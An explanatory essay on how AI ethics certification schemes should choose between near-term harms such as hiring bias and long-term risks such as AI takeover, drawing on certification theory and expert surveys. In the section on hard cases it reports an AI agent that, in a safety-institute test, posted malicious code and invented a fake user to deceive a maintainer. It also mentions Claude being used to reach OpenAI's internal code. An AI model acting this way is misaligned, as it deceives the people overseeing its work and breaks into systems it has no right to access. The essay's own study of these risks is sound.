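# Whether AI ethics certification should put near-term or long-term risks first

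## What an AI certificate is, and why it must choose among risks

Certification is a formal statement that a product, process, person or organisation meets specified criteria. Examples include the EnergyStar label on efficient household appliances in the United States, the ISO 9001 standard for quality management, and the CE mark on many goods sold in the European Union. Since the late 2010s, governments, standards bodies and private groups have offered or proposed certificates confirming that an AI system, or the company behind it, meets some standard of ethical or trustworthy conduct.

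A certification scheme is an organised programme of this kind, with its own criteria, assessors and rules. Its scope is the set of risks that its criteria cover, and somebody has to decide how wide that scope should be. AI experts disagree about which risks should get the most effort. Some would focus on near-term risks, meaning harms of a kind that AI systems already in use cause or could soon cause, such as discrimination, loss of privacy or fraud. Others would put long-term risks first, meaning very severe, society-wide harm that they expect mainly from more capable AI. A scheme cannot easily be neutral in this disagreement, because its list of criteria already amounts to a position.

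*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) adapted the broad definition of certification given above from an international standard on conformity assessment. The paper applied management scholars' findings about certificates in other industries to AI. Its definition allows self-certification, in which a company vouches for its own product. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) uses the word more narrowly, for attestation by an independent body. The broad sense is more useful for discussing scope, since a company that certifies itself must also decide which risks to check.

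### One application, five roles

Imagine a company that sells software for sorting job applications. The software scores each candidate, and employers interview the high scorers. To assure buyers that the scoring is fair, the company applies to a certification scheme run by a professional association. An auditing firm examines the software and reports to the association, which issues the certificate.

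In Cihon and colleagues' terms, the software is the object of certification and the company is the applicant. From here on, "candidates" means the people looking for work, not the company. The auditing firm is the assessor, the association is the certifier, and the audience is the employers who may buy the software, plus any interested candidates and regulators. One organisation can hold several of these roles. If the association did its own auditing, it would be both assessor and certifier. A company that certifies itself is both applicant and certifier, which creates a conflict of interest.

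These parties learn very different amounts from the certification. The company already knows how it built the software, and it learns whether the product meets external criteria and where it falls short. The auditing firm learns more than any other outsider, because it can ask for scoring records and test results. The association learns what the auditors choose to report. An employer learns that the software passed, plus whatever the association has published about the criteria, and a candidate may never hear of the certificate.

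Jahn, Schramm and Spiller (2003) pointed out in *Zur Glaubwürdigkeit von Zertifizierungssystemen*, an economic analysis of food labels, that the supplier under inspection usually hires the inspector. The supplier wants the certificate with as little trouble as possible, so it has a reason to pick an inspector known for leniency. The inspector is paid the market price and so earns more by checking less. Jahn and colleagues cite a German scandal in which a pesticide-contaminated warehouse tainted a large amount of organic grain and the certifying company did not notice.

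### What outsiders cannot see

Economists call a gap in knowledge between insiders and outsiders an information asymmetry. The gap is wide in AI because the systems are complex and opaque, and most users lack the data and expertise to examine them. An employer comparing three vendors cannot tell which product is the fairest and, after buying one, cannot easily check whether the vendor still keeps its promises after each update.

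In 1970, George Akerlof described a market in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones. They discount every seller's claims alike, so a seller who has paid for quality cannot charge for it. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue that AI now has such a market. They cite a small survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Voluntary disclosure is a limited remedy because a firm that publishes its system's flaws reveals them to regulators, plaintiffs and competitors, while a rival that publishes little avoids that exposure. Certification avoids part of this problem because an assessor can examine the flaws in confidence and release only the verdict.

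Certificates matter most for qualities that a buyer cannot check by inspecting or trying the product. Cihon and colleagues borrow two terms for these qualities from research on food labels.

A credence attribute is one that outsiders can establish only through repeated observation or at great cost. Bias is the standard AI example. A candidate rejected by hiring software cannot infer anything about bias from that one decision, but someone with the records of 200 candidates can. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple illustration. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the ratio of the lower to the higher is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, although the rule is a rough guide and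 not the legal test of discrimination. The ratio in this example is exactly four-fifths, and it would fall below the threshold, to 0.78, if the software advanced 39 women instead of 40.

A Potemkin attribute, named after the sham villages of Russian legend, is one that outside observation cannot reveal. Jahn and colleagues illustrate the difference with food. A laboratory can find a contaminant in a finished product, but it cannot establish that a farmer kept the animals humanely. The way the company tested the hiring software before release is also a Potemkin attribute. The company might have run the fairness test on six sets of data and kept only the best result. An assessor needs access to the company's internal records because only they would show this; the software's later decisions would not.

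Jahn and colleagues add that the label is also a Potemkin good to most consumers, who cannot judge its criteria or the rigour of the inspection very well. A certificate therefore reduces the information asymmetry but also shifts it, because people who could not judge the software now have to judge the scheme. An employer who sees "ethical AI" on a product will not easily find out which risks the scheme omits.

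### Two ways for a certificate to fail

Management scholars distinguish two kinds of failure in certification, and they call for different remedies.

Symbol-substance decoupling occurs when a certification decision does not match the facts. The certifier either attests that an object meets the criteria when it does not (a false positive) or rejects an object that does meet them (a false negative). Suppose the scheme for hiring software requires a selection ratio of at least 0.8, and the auditors arrive at the figures above. Suppose also that another 20 candidates did not state their sex, and that all were women and none advanced. The women's selection rate is then 40 out of 120, or about 0.33, and the true ratio is about 0.67. If the auditors drop the 20 incomplete records, they will report 0.8 and the software will pass.

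The numbers are invented, but the problem occurs in practice. Gerchick and colleagues studied 116 bias audits that employers and vendors published under Local Law 144, New York City's law on automated hiring tools. They found that many of the tools could violate the four-fifths rule after accounting for missing demographic data. The remedies that Cihon and colleagues draw from earlier research are mostly about diligence: repeat the assessment regularly, use qualified independent assessors who gather their own evidence, and make failure expensive for the applicant.

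In means-ends decoupling, the applicant meets the criteria, but meeting them does not achieve what the scheme's founders wanted. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) argued that scholars had concentrated on gaps between policy and practice and had overlooked this more consequential gap between means and ends.

Local Law 144 is a good AI example, although it mandates audits and does not issue certificates. An employer must have had the tool audited within the past year and must publish a summary of the results. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool advances women at a third of the rate of men can still fully comply with the audit requirement. The required statistics cover sex and race or ethnicity, but not disability, age or pregnancy. Research cited by Gerchick and colleagues found that industry lobbying helped shape that omission.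 Enforcement has also been poor, though even flawless enforcement would only have produced more audits of the same kind. The New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

Cihon and colleagues list several ways this sort of failure can happen. Criteria can be too uniform or go out of date. For example, a rule that developers must use a particular demographically diverse dataset becomes a handicap once a better dataset exists. Criteria can also cause harm elsewhere, as when a performance standard pushes developers to use more computing power and therefore more energy. Or they can be too rigid to let an applicant use a better solution.

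Fixing one failure can make the other worse. In *Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, Wijen (2014) studied voluntary sustainability standards and argued that this trade-off is inherent wherever cause and effect are hard to trace. Concrete, uniform rules make cheating easier to catch, so certificates become more accurate. But such rules fit varied local circumstances badly and discourage the judgement that reaching the goal may require. Wijen argued that designers cannot remove the trade-off but can reduce it, for instance by getting adopters to internalise the goals or by writing standards for narrow niches.

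Researchers still disagree about how well certificates achieve their aims in older fields. Cihon and colleagues are encouraged by ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, because studies link the certificate to better management practices, and those practices to better environmental performance. Wijen judged the evidence on sustainability standards as a whole inconclusive, with some studies showing a benefit and others showing none or even a negative correlation. Both cite a 2005 study by King, Lenox and Terlaak, but on opposite sides of the question. The two readings are compatible if the management practices produce the benefit and the certificate itself adds little. That would be discouraging for anyone who expects certificates to change how companies build AI.

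### An accurate certificate for the wrong problem

Now suppose the hiring scheme has neither fault, so the auditors measure discrimination correctly and certified software does treat men and women more equally. A privacy campaigner, or a researcher who fears that much more capable systems will escape human control, may still object that the scheme focuses on the wrong problem. The auditors cannot answer this objection with test results, because the results only show that the software meets the criteria, and the objection is to the choice of criteria.

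Cihon and colleagues describe this question as "related to" means-ends decoupling, but stop short of calling it an example. They have some reason for caution. Means-ends decoupling is a failure by the designers' own standards, and a scheme meant only to reduce hiring discrimination has not failed in that sense if it does so. But a certificate for "ethical" or "trustworthy" AI implies much more. If its criteria cover only discrimination, the scheme will not achieve most of what the certificate implies. For schemes with broad aims, then, the choice of risks is a means-ends problem, and better auditing will not fix a bad choice.

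A scheme also cannot avoid choosing by covering everything, because every added criterion costs money to assess, and burdensome assessments drive away applicants who would have passed. Wijen observed that developers of sustainability standards concentrate on the issues that seem most salient to them, because the list of candidate issues is long, their resources are limited and they have no objective basis for ranking the issues. When several parties write a standard together, their bargaining power helps determine what it includes.

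The Schwartz Reisman Institute working group argued that governments, not standards bodies, should decide what society wants from AI, because only governments have the democratic backing to do so. A government decision would have more legitimacy, but it would be no easier to make, since officials would be taking advice from the same divided experts.

Cihon and colleagues discuss the division in a single paragraph. They write that choosing which problems a scheme should focus on is ultimately a question of ethics, and that opinions vary. Their example is the split among AI experts between near-term and long-term AI. Schemes may sometimes need to take sides on such a question, so they "cannot please everyone" and some people will argue that they work on the wrong issues. A broad theme may not avoid this, because it may appeal to everybody at first and lose them once they find that they interpret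 it differently. Cihon and colleagues advise the people who design a scheme to consult many kinds of stakeholders and take care to reconcile their views.

This is sensible but thin on evidence and detail. The paragraph cites only one work on the split among experts, *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018), and Baum is also the 2021 paper's fourth author. Baum acknowledges that the account of the two factions is a generalisation, drawn from reading, observation and dealings with both camps, and neither paper offers a survey of how many experts hold each view. The advice to reconcile stakeholders includes no procedure, so a scheme's developers would not learn whom to invite or what to do if those people still disagreed at the end.

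Two questions therefore remain open: which risks an AI ethics certificate should put first, and what a certification scheme should do while well-informed people still disagree about the answer.

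## What counts as a near-term or a long-term risk

In arguments over AI, people use "near-term" and "long-term" to describe when a harm might happen, how advanced a system is, how well anyone understands a harm, or how bad that harm could be. A certification scheme that promises to cover "near-term risks" may therefore leave its assessors unsure what to check.

### Presentists and futurists

Baum reduced each faction's position to a single claim. Futurists hold that "attention should go to the potential for radically transformative long-term AI", and presentists that "attention should go to existing and near-term AI". The two claims are compatible. Baum says some experts support both, and there may even be some who support neither. The claims conflict only when there is too little attention, money or assessors' time for everything, which is normal for a certification scheme.

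Baum found two separate motives among futurists. Some want to build a machine with general intelligence, one that can think across many domains at a human level or above. Both this ambition and the worry about it are as old as the field. In 1965 the early AI researcher I. J. Good warned of machines that would improve themselves until they far surpassed human intelligence. Other futurists start from ethics. If all lives count equally, future lives arguably count too, and they could far outnumber the people alive today. These futurists look for anything that could change the course of civilisation. AI is one candidate, along with nuclear war and global warming, and it concerns them even if the chance is small or the change is centuries away.

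Presentism became common when early predictions of human-level machines failed. Most researchers turned to narrow systems they could build and test, and some avoided talk of superhuman AI because they feared losing respectability. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, said worrying about future AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Other presentists care most about present injustice. Kate Crawford, then at Microsoft, argued in 2016 that fear of superintelligence distracts from the sexism and racism that developers are already building into software that categorises people.

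Only part of each faction has a stake in what a certificate covers. A researcher who finds general intelligence fascinating, or who prefers testable problems, may have no opinion about which harms an assessor should look for. The dispute over scope is mainly between people who worry about present injustice and people who worry about future generations. Baum noticed the irony that the belief that people count equally is a reason to fight racial bias, yet it also leads some futurists to pay racial bias little attention. Baum proposes reconciling the two groups through their shared concern for society.

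### Four dimensions behind two words

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, looked at how earlier writers had used "near-term" and "long-term" and found that even a single author could switch meanings. Miles Brundage, for example, defined near-term issues as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues as those that arise only, or to a much greater extent, once AI is far more advanced. AI-assisted hacking fits both definitions, while a slow change in privacy norms that today's software causes but nobody notices for 20 years fits neither.

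Prunkl and Whittlestone separated four dimensions on which priorities can differ:

- Capabilities: whether to focus on current AI systems or on much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether to focus on immediate effects on society or on effects much further into the future.
- Certainty: whether to focus on harms that are fairly certain and well understood or on more speculative ones.
- Extremity: whether to consider harms of every size or to give priority to very large ones.

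Each dimension is a scale with many intermediate positions. Capabilities and impacts both concern time, but a risk can be near-term on one and long-term on the other, because a simple system can have effects that last for generations. Certainty and extremity concern the nature of the harm, and Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that they often explain why a researcher chose a topic. Anyone who wants to work on the largest possible harms will probably have to accept more speculation.

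People can also share a priority for different reasons. One person may favour work on discrimination because advanced AI seems far off, while another expects advanced AI soon but thinks society owes most to those who are worst off. New evidence about the pace of AI progress might change the first person's mind but would not change the second's. The people running a certification scheme cannot tell which of the two they could persuade if they know only that both are "near-term people".

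### Etzioni against Bostrom

A dispute from 2016 shows how the terms "near-term" and "long-term" can mislead. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that AI far more intelligent than people could be an existential threat, meaning one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, responded with a survey sent to 193 fellows of the AAAI, a scientific association for AI. In the survey, which AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* summarises, he asked only when they thought "we will achieve Superintelligence". Of the 80 who replied, none said within 10 years, 6 said in 10 to 25 years, 54 said in more than 25 years and 20 said never. Etzioni described 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that the experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity.

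In November 2016, Dafoe and Russell's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* pointed out that Etzioni's survey had not asked about threats. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, was one of the respondents, and he was worried even though he had answered "more than 25 years". Bostrom's book stated explicitly that an imminent breakthrough was "no part of the argument". Dafoe and Russell added that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, which the World Economic Forum published in 2014, had made a similar defence. It predicted that human-level AI would arrive later than most AI scientists expected, but argued that research should start anyway because making such AI safe would take several decades.

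Etzioni treated a claim about how extreme a risk is as a claim about when it will arrive. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was about how important and how feasible it is to work on the problem today, which no survey about when superintelligence will arrive could settle. Two people who both expect superintelligence in 40 years may disagree completely about what to do now if one thinks preparing will take 40 years and the other thinks nobody can usefully start for another 30. In a published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous insult to Bostrom and defended the use of data, but did not address the point about dates.

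*Why They Disagree* (2025), which mapped arguments about AI risk, recorded two speakers who argued that a distant timeline makes the risk less urgent. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), a critique of existential-risk claims, lists misaligned superintelligence as both "hypothetical" and "5-10+ years" away. Being hypothetical and being years away are separate objections, since a hypothetical harm could still be possible next year.

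### Four hard cases

Many risks do not sit at the same end of all four scales. The table shows where four risks that a certification scheme might have to consider fall on each scale.

| Risk | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial bias in criminal risk scores | Simple software, in use for years | Immediate, with possible effects over decades | Unequal error rates on record; experts dispute their cause and meaning | Grave for individuals and groups; not a threat to civilisation |
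| AI-assisted cyberattack | Current systems; better ones would raise the danger | Mostly immediate | High for ordinary crime, low for a catastrophe | From one company's loss to mass harm |
| Gradual concentration of power | Current systems and steady improvement, with no sudden leap | Builds up over years and may be irreversible | Plausible mechanism, speculative end point | From unfair markets to permanent loss of human influence |
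| AI takeover | Systems too capable for people to stop | Possible within three years, and perhaps permanent | Speculative, with no precedent | Existential at worst |

The best-known criminal risk score is COMPAS, a program that parts of the United States use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) recounts what journalists found in 2016. The program did not use race as an input, and it predicted reoffending correctly 61% of the time. But black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled higher-risk and not reoffend, while white defendants were much more likely to be labelled lower-risk and commit other crimes. The maker disputed the charge of bias. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) includes the view that the score may reflect racial bias in the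 justice system and in society rather than a fault in the algorithm.

Baum suggested that racial bias of this kind may have limited long-term effect, at least compared with transformative AI. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices from current algorithms could instead have lasting and even irreversible consequences for inequality. A wrong score that sends a defendant to prison can affect that person for years. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) found no racial disparity in reoffending within COMPAS risk groups at short follow-up, but suggested that housing, employment and social support may shape reoffending over time. People can lose their homes and jobs when they go to prison, so a wrong score today might make a new offence more likely years later, and that offence would then enter the records that developers use to build the next score. This loop is a conjecture that the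 study did not test, but if it is real, very simple software can cause harm that continues after the software is no longer used.

AI-assisted cyberattacks need no future technology either. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) mentions researchers who used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to reach OpenAI's internal code. How bad such attacks could become is much less certain. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts in late 2025 about harms over the following five years. Those who rated AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks gave, on average, a 21% chance of a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, if nobody took extra precautions. The category also includes biological and autonomous weapons, so the figure for cyberattacks alone would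 presumably be lower. Saeri and colleagues note that such estimates can be based partly on past cybercrime, whereas misaligned AI and the centralisation of power have no historical base rates.

Concentration of power is hard to classify because it might never involve a dramatic event. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people reasonably well partly because they need human workers, consumers and taxpayers. As AI replaces human labour, that need shrinks. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits, for instance, has less reason to represent its citizens. Companies that profit from the change can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which speeds it up. All of this could happen without any AI system suddenly becoming more capable or plotting against anyone.

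Power might end up with a few people or with the AI systems themselves. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) concentrates on the first possibility, in which AI entrenches a totalitarian regime or a handful of corporations. Kulveit and colleagues stress that much of the power could pass to AI at the expense of all humans. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. The severity of disempowerment is also easy to underrate because nobody has to die. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts permanent disempowerment as existential even if people survive in material comfort, while a civilisation-scale disaster is not existential if humanity can recover from it.

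AI takeover is the standard example of a long-term risk, and its expected date has moved the most. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Field, *'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia, 2026). He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems would pursue goals and "call the shots", and a person who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one who tried to stop the US military (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" over the three years if development continues as fast as possible. A few days later, according to Constantin, he said the risk for the next year alone was nearer 10% than 1%. Christiano had by then joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but was speaking as a private citizen.

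These numbers are one expert's judgement, and there are no past takeovers to check them against. Christiano did cite a real incident from a test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on a public site and then created a fake user to persuade the human maintainer to accept it. The agent was deceiving people to finish a task, which is disturbing but far less serious than seizing control of a country.

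Even so, the estimate makes it hard to define "long-term" by date. If Christiano is right, a takeover could happen while a defendant sentenced today on the basis of a wrong score is still in prison. Takeover belongs with the long-term risks because it depends on more capable AI, has no precedent and could be permanent, but none of these features determines when it would happen. The estimate is also a problem for Etzioni's rule, since someone who ignored superintelligence in 2016 because it was more than 25 years away would need a new reason to ignore it after accepting a forecast like Christiano's.

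### Keeping the labels, but not in the scope statement

Many people dislike both labels, with some reason. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, object that "near-term" is inaccurate, because bias and inequality will persist for the foreseeable future, and that it can belittle people by implying they are short-sighted. "Long-term" is probably inaccurate too, since AI that escapes control may do significant harm within a decade, and it can sound self-congratulatory, as if its users saw further than everyone else. Bristow and colleagues add that there are many more than two camps, including computer-security professionals, open-source developers and people outside the rich countries, whose views don't follow this division. They think the two best-known camps both worry that design flaws in today's technology will be harder to reverse later.

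"Ethics" and "safety" would be no better as names for the two sides. Bristow and colleagues point out that calling one side "ethics" ignores that concern for future generations is itself an ethical position. Calling the other side "safety" implies that a biased policing tool is not a safety problem for the people it harms. "Near-term" and "long-term" are at least the terms most of the literature uses, and Prunkl and Whittlestone accept that they describe recognisable clusters of issues. These names cause little confusion as long as nobody takes "long-term" to indicate when a harm will happen. The near-term cluster includes biased risk scores, ordinary hacking and unfair market power. The long-term cluster includes AI takeover, catastrophic cyberattacks and a permanent loss of human influence.

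A scheme's statement of scope needs to be more precise than "near-term" or "long-term", because buyers will rely on it. A buyer who reads that a certificate excludes "long-term risks" might reasonably assume that none of those risks could occur before the certificate expires. Prunkl and Whittlestone advise researchers to be specific about what they mean by the terms and to state the assumptions behind their priorities. A scheme should therefore name the harm, the system and version, the period, the severity at which the harm counts, and the evidence the assessor will accept. It should also list the main risks it leaves out.

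The scheme for hiring software could state that its certificate is valid for 12 months after the audit and covers differences in how often version 3 of the product selects men and women, as measured in the vendor's records. The certificate would not cover other forms of discrimination, privacy or security. A scheme for general-purpose models could state that it tests whether the model, as released, can help a user carry out a cyberattack that causes more than $100 million in damage.

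The survey by Saeri and colleagues is a useful model because it named 24 risks, fixed a five-year horizon and defined five levels of severity. It also shows how hard it is to write thresholds, since a loss of $50 billion falls into a gap between its "severe" and "catastrophic" levels. Saeri and colleagues also concede that "authoritarian lock-in", which their scale treats as equivalent to a million deaths, may belong nearer to a hundred million. For harms such as the concentration of power, a certification scheme would do better to describe the outcome itself than to convert it into deaths or dollars. One such outcome is a single company's control of a service that a whole country depends on.

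## What surveys show about how experts are divided

Baum did not count the presentists and futurists among AI experts. Several research teams have since surveyed AI researchers about risk. In one survey, only about 3% named existential risk when asked for their main worry about AI. In another, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. These results can both be right, because a researcher can consider such an outcome possible and still worry more about something else.

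Four surveys supply most of the evidence. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. It appeared in October 2025, two years after the fieldwork. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider group, researchers with AI papers on a preprint server. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) was a much smaller survey that also tested how well respondents knew the ideas of AI safety research. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds.

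| Survey | Fieldwork | Who answered | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 5–24 October 2023 | 2,778 authors from six leading AI venues | 15% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 20 June–22 July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI preprints | 7.6% started, 5.3% finished |
| Field | 2024 or early 2025 | 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students | 10% |
| Saeri and colleagues | September–November 2025 | 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries | 20% of the 826 people invited directly or by referral; unknown for the rest |

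These surveys measure which concerns people raise unprompted, which they endorse when they see them written down, how likely they think a catastrophe is, and what they would prioritise.

| What it measures | Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted worry | O’Donovan and colleagues | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | Malicious use 10.6%, misinformation 8.8%, existential risk 3.4% |
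| Endorsement | O’Donovan and colleagues | How AI could harm people's lives (choose any from a list) | Misinformation 77%, use of data without consent 65%, cybercrime 59% |
| Endorsement | Grace and colleagues | How much concern each of 11 scenarios deserves over 30 years | "Substantial" or "extreme" for false information 86%, for dangerous groups making powerful tools 73% |
| Endorsement | Field | Agreement with nine statements | Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks 77%; such risks are generally overstated 43% |
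| Probability | Grace and colleagues | Chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 41% to 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the wording |
| Probability | Saeri and colleagues | Chance of each of five levels of harm within five years, for each risk | At least a 10% chance of catastrophe from 18 of 24 risks |
| Priority | Grace and colleagues | How much society should prioritise AI safety research, compared with now | 70% said more |
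| Priority (roughly) | Saeri and colleagues | The three risks of most concern over five years | Weapons and cyberattacks came top, with 26.8% |

### What researchers raise unprompted

In O'Donovan and colleagues' sample, 3,718 people answered the open question. The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three per answer. No category reached 11%. They call the low figure for existential risk a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on long-term, speculative risks, and recommend that policymakers and researchers work on the harms that already cause clear concern.

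The figure for existential risk is low partly because the category is narrow. Worries about "alignment and control", meaning whether AI systems will act on human values and stay under human control, made up another 4.0%. Advanced AI accounted for 2.0%, unspecified fears about safety for 1.6% and human disempowerment for 1.0%. Together with existential risk, these categories total 12.0%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into two of them.

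The standard near-term harms made up a similar share of answers, at most 9.4%, with bias at 4.5%, privacy at 4.0% and fraud at 0.9%. On this evidence, neither side of the dispute speaks for most AI researchers. More of them brought up misuse, misinformation, jobs, hype or the public's poor understanding of AI.

The largest category, malicious use, could count as either a near-term or a long-term risk. A phone scam and an engineered virus are both malicious uses of AI, but they differ greatly in severity. Karanam, who sorted the answers, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few people who worried about misuse described a specific case. The answers therefore don't show that the other 97% of researchers were worried about near-term harms.

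O'Donovan and colleagues also asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, without defining the term. Fifty-one percent thought so and 24% disagreed. Believers were more likely than disbelievers to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%) and less likely to name hype (2% against 10%). These differences fit Baum's account of the two factions. But believers were also more likely to name privacy (5% against 2%), which is hard to explain if people who expect AGI neglect ordinary harms.

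Women named bias twice as often as men did (8% against 4%), but they were only 18% of the respondents. In a sample with equal numbers of men and women, about 6% would have named bias, and it would have ranked just behind jobs.

### What a list changes

The same researchers gave very different answers when they could choose from a list. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reports that 77% selected misinformation and fake news, almost nine times the share who named misinformation in the open question. It also reports that 65% selected the use of personal data without consent, about 16 times the 4.0% who had named privacy.

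The questions differed in three ways. The open question asked for one worry, but people could tick as many items on the list as they liked. The list also reminded them of harms they might not have thought of. And ticking a box meant only that AI *could* harm people's lives in that way, a much weaker claim than that this harm worried them most. The survey cannot show how much each difference contributed. How the open answers were sorted explains little of the gap. Even if manipulation, low-quality AI content and the difficulty of telling AI from human content were all counted as misinformation, the total would be at most 12.5%.

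O’Donovan and colleagues took the list from a survey of British adults by the Office for National Statistics (2023), which asked about effects on "your life". The public's top three were the same as the researchers', in a slightly different order: use of data without consent (72%), difficulty telling whether news is fake (68%) and cybercrime (60%). O’Donovan and colleagues consider this agreement notable. Some of it may be due to the list, since both groups had the same options and a question about people's lives brings everyday harms to mind.

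When a list does include long-term risks, many researchers are concerned about those as well. Grace and colleagues' 11 scenarios ranged from biased hiring to a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with wrongly set goals. For each one, more than 30% of respondents thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Respondents did not have to choose between scenarios, and many were evidently concerned about more than one.

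The scope of a certification scheme based on expert opinion could be very different depending on how the experts were asked. Privacy would tie with inaccurate output, at 4.0% each, if the scheme were based on the open question, but would rank second overall if it were based on the list.

### How likely researchers think extinction is

Grace and colleagues asked about extreme outcomes in four ways. Nearly all respondents were asked a general question about the long-run effect of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" effect such as human extinction. The mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave at least 10%.

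Each respondent also received one of three more direct questions, assigned at random. When the question was about AI causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, 47% gave at least a 10% chance. The share was 41% when the question was limited to the next 100 years, and 51% when the stated cause was humans' inability to control AI.

That last result is odd because loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. The difference between 47% and 51% is small enough to be chance, but we would expect a clear drop. Perhaps naming a specific cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

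Wording had a much larger effect on estimates of timing. Some respondents gave the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of being feasible, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave the probability for fixed years, and their answers implied 34 years. Grace and colleagues also cite a study by Karger and colleagues in which the public's estimates of existential risk from AI were lower by a factor of almost a million when people first saw examples of the odds of rare events.

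Critics have objected to the survey's framing and to who took part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, says he read the questions and declined to take part because many of them seemed to assume an existential-risk perspective. O'Donovan and colleagues make a similar complaint, adding that AI Impacts, the organisation behind the survey, focuses on existential risk, and that asking for probabilities reveals little about how varied or uncertain researchers' views are.

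Respondents' probabilities varied a great deal, and 64% gave some chance to both an extremely good and an extremely bad outcome, so the criticism about variety is too strong. In a separate survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, the largest group (40.9%) also saw both high risks and high benefits.

Grace and colleagues also took precautions against a skewed sample. They paid participants $50 and described the topic vaguely, as the future of AI progress. Only 10.3% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so most were not committed campaigners. When the team compared samples of respondents and non-respondents, the clearest difference was that industry researchers were under-represented among respondents. But industry and academic researchers gave the same median estimate of the chance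 of extinction, 5%.

Dietterich's objection is still a good one in a different sense. The survey shows how researchers answer when asked about extinction, but we can't tell from those answers how often they think about it or how much effort they would devote to it.

The level of the estimates is also uncertain. In 2022 Karger and colleagues asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, for the chance that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100. The median was 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. These figures should be lower than Grace and colleagues', because they exclude disempowerment and stop at 2100. But both groups answered the same question, and the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

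### The Delphi study

For each risk, the experts in Saeri and colleagues' study divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, once assuming that governments and organisations would carry on as they are and once assuming that they would take pragmatic, cost-effective measures.

The top level covered ten areas of harm, including deaths, financial loss, privacy and democracy. Of two experts who gave misinformation a 15% chance of catastrophe, one might have imagined riots that kill a million people and the other the collapse of democracy. A million deaths is about one eight-thousandth of the deaths in human extinction. The financial threshold is also fairly low for a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues raised it from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot test, because some AI risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage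 a year. A type of fraud that cost the world $20 billion a year would still reach the new threshold within the five-year horizon if an expert added up the years.

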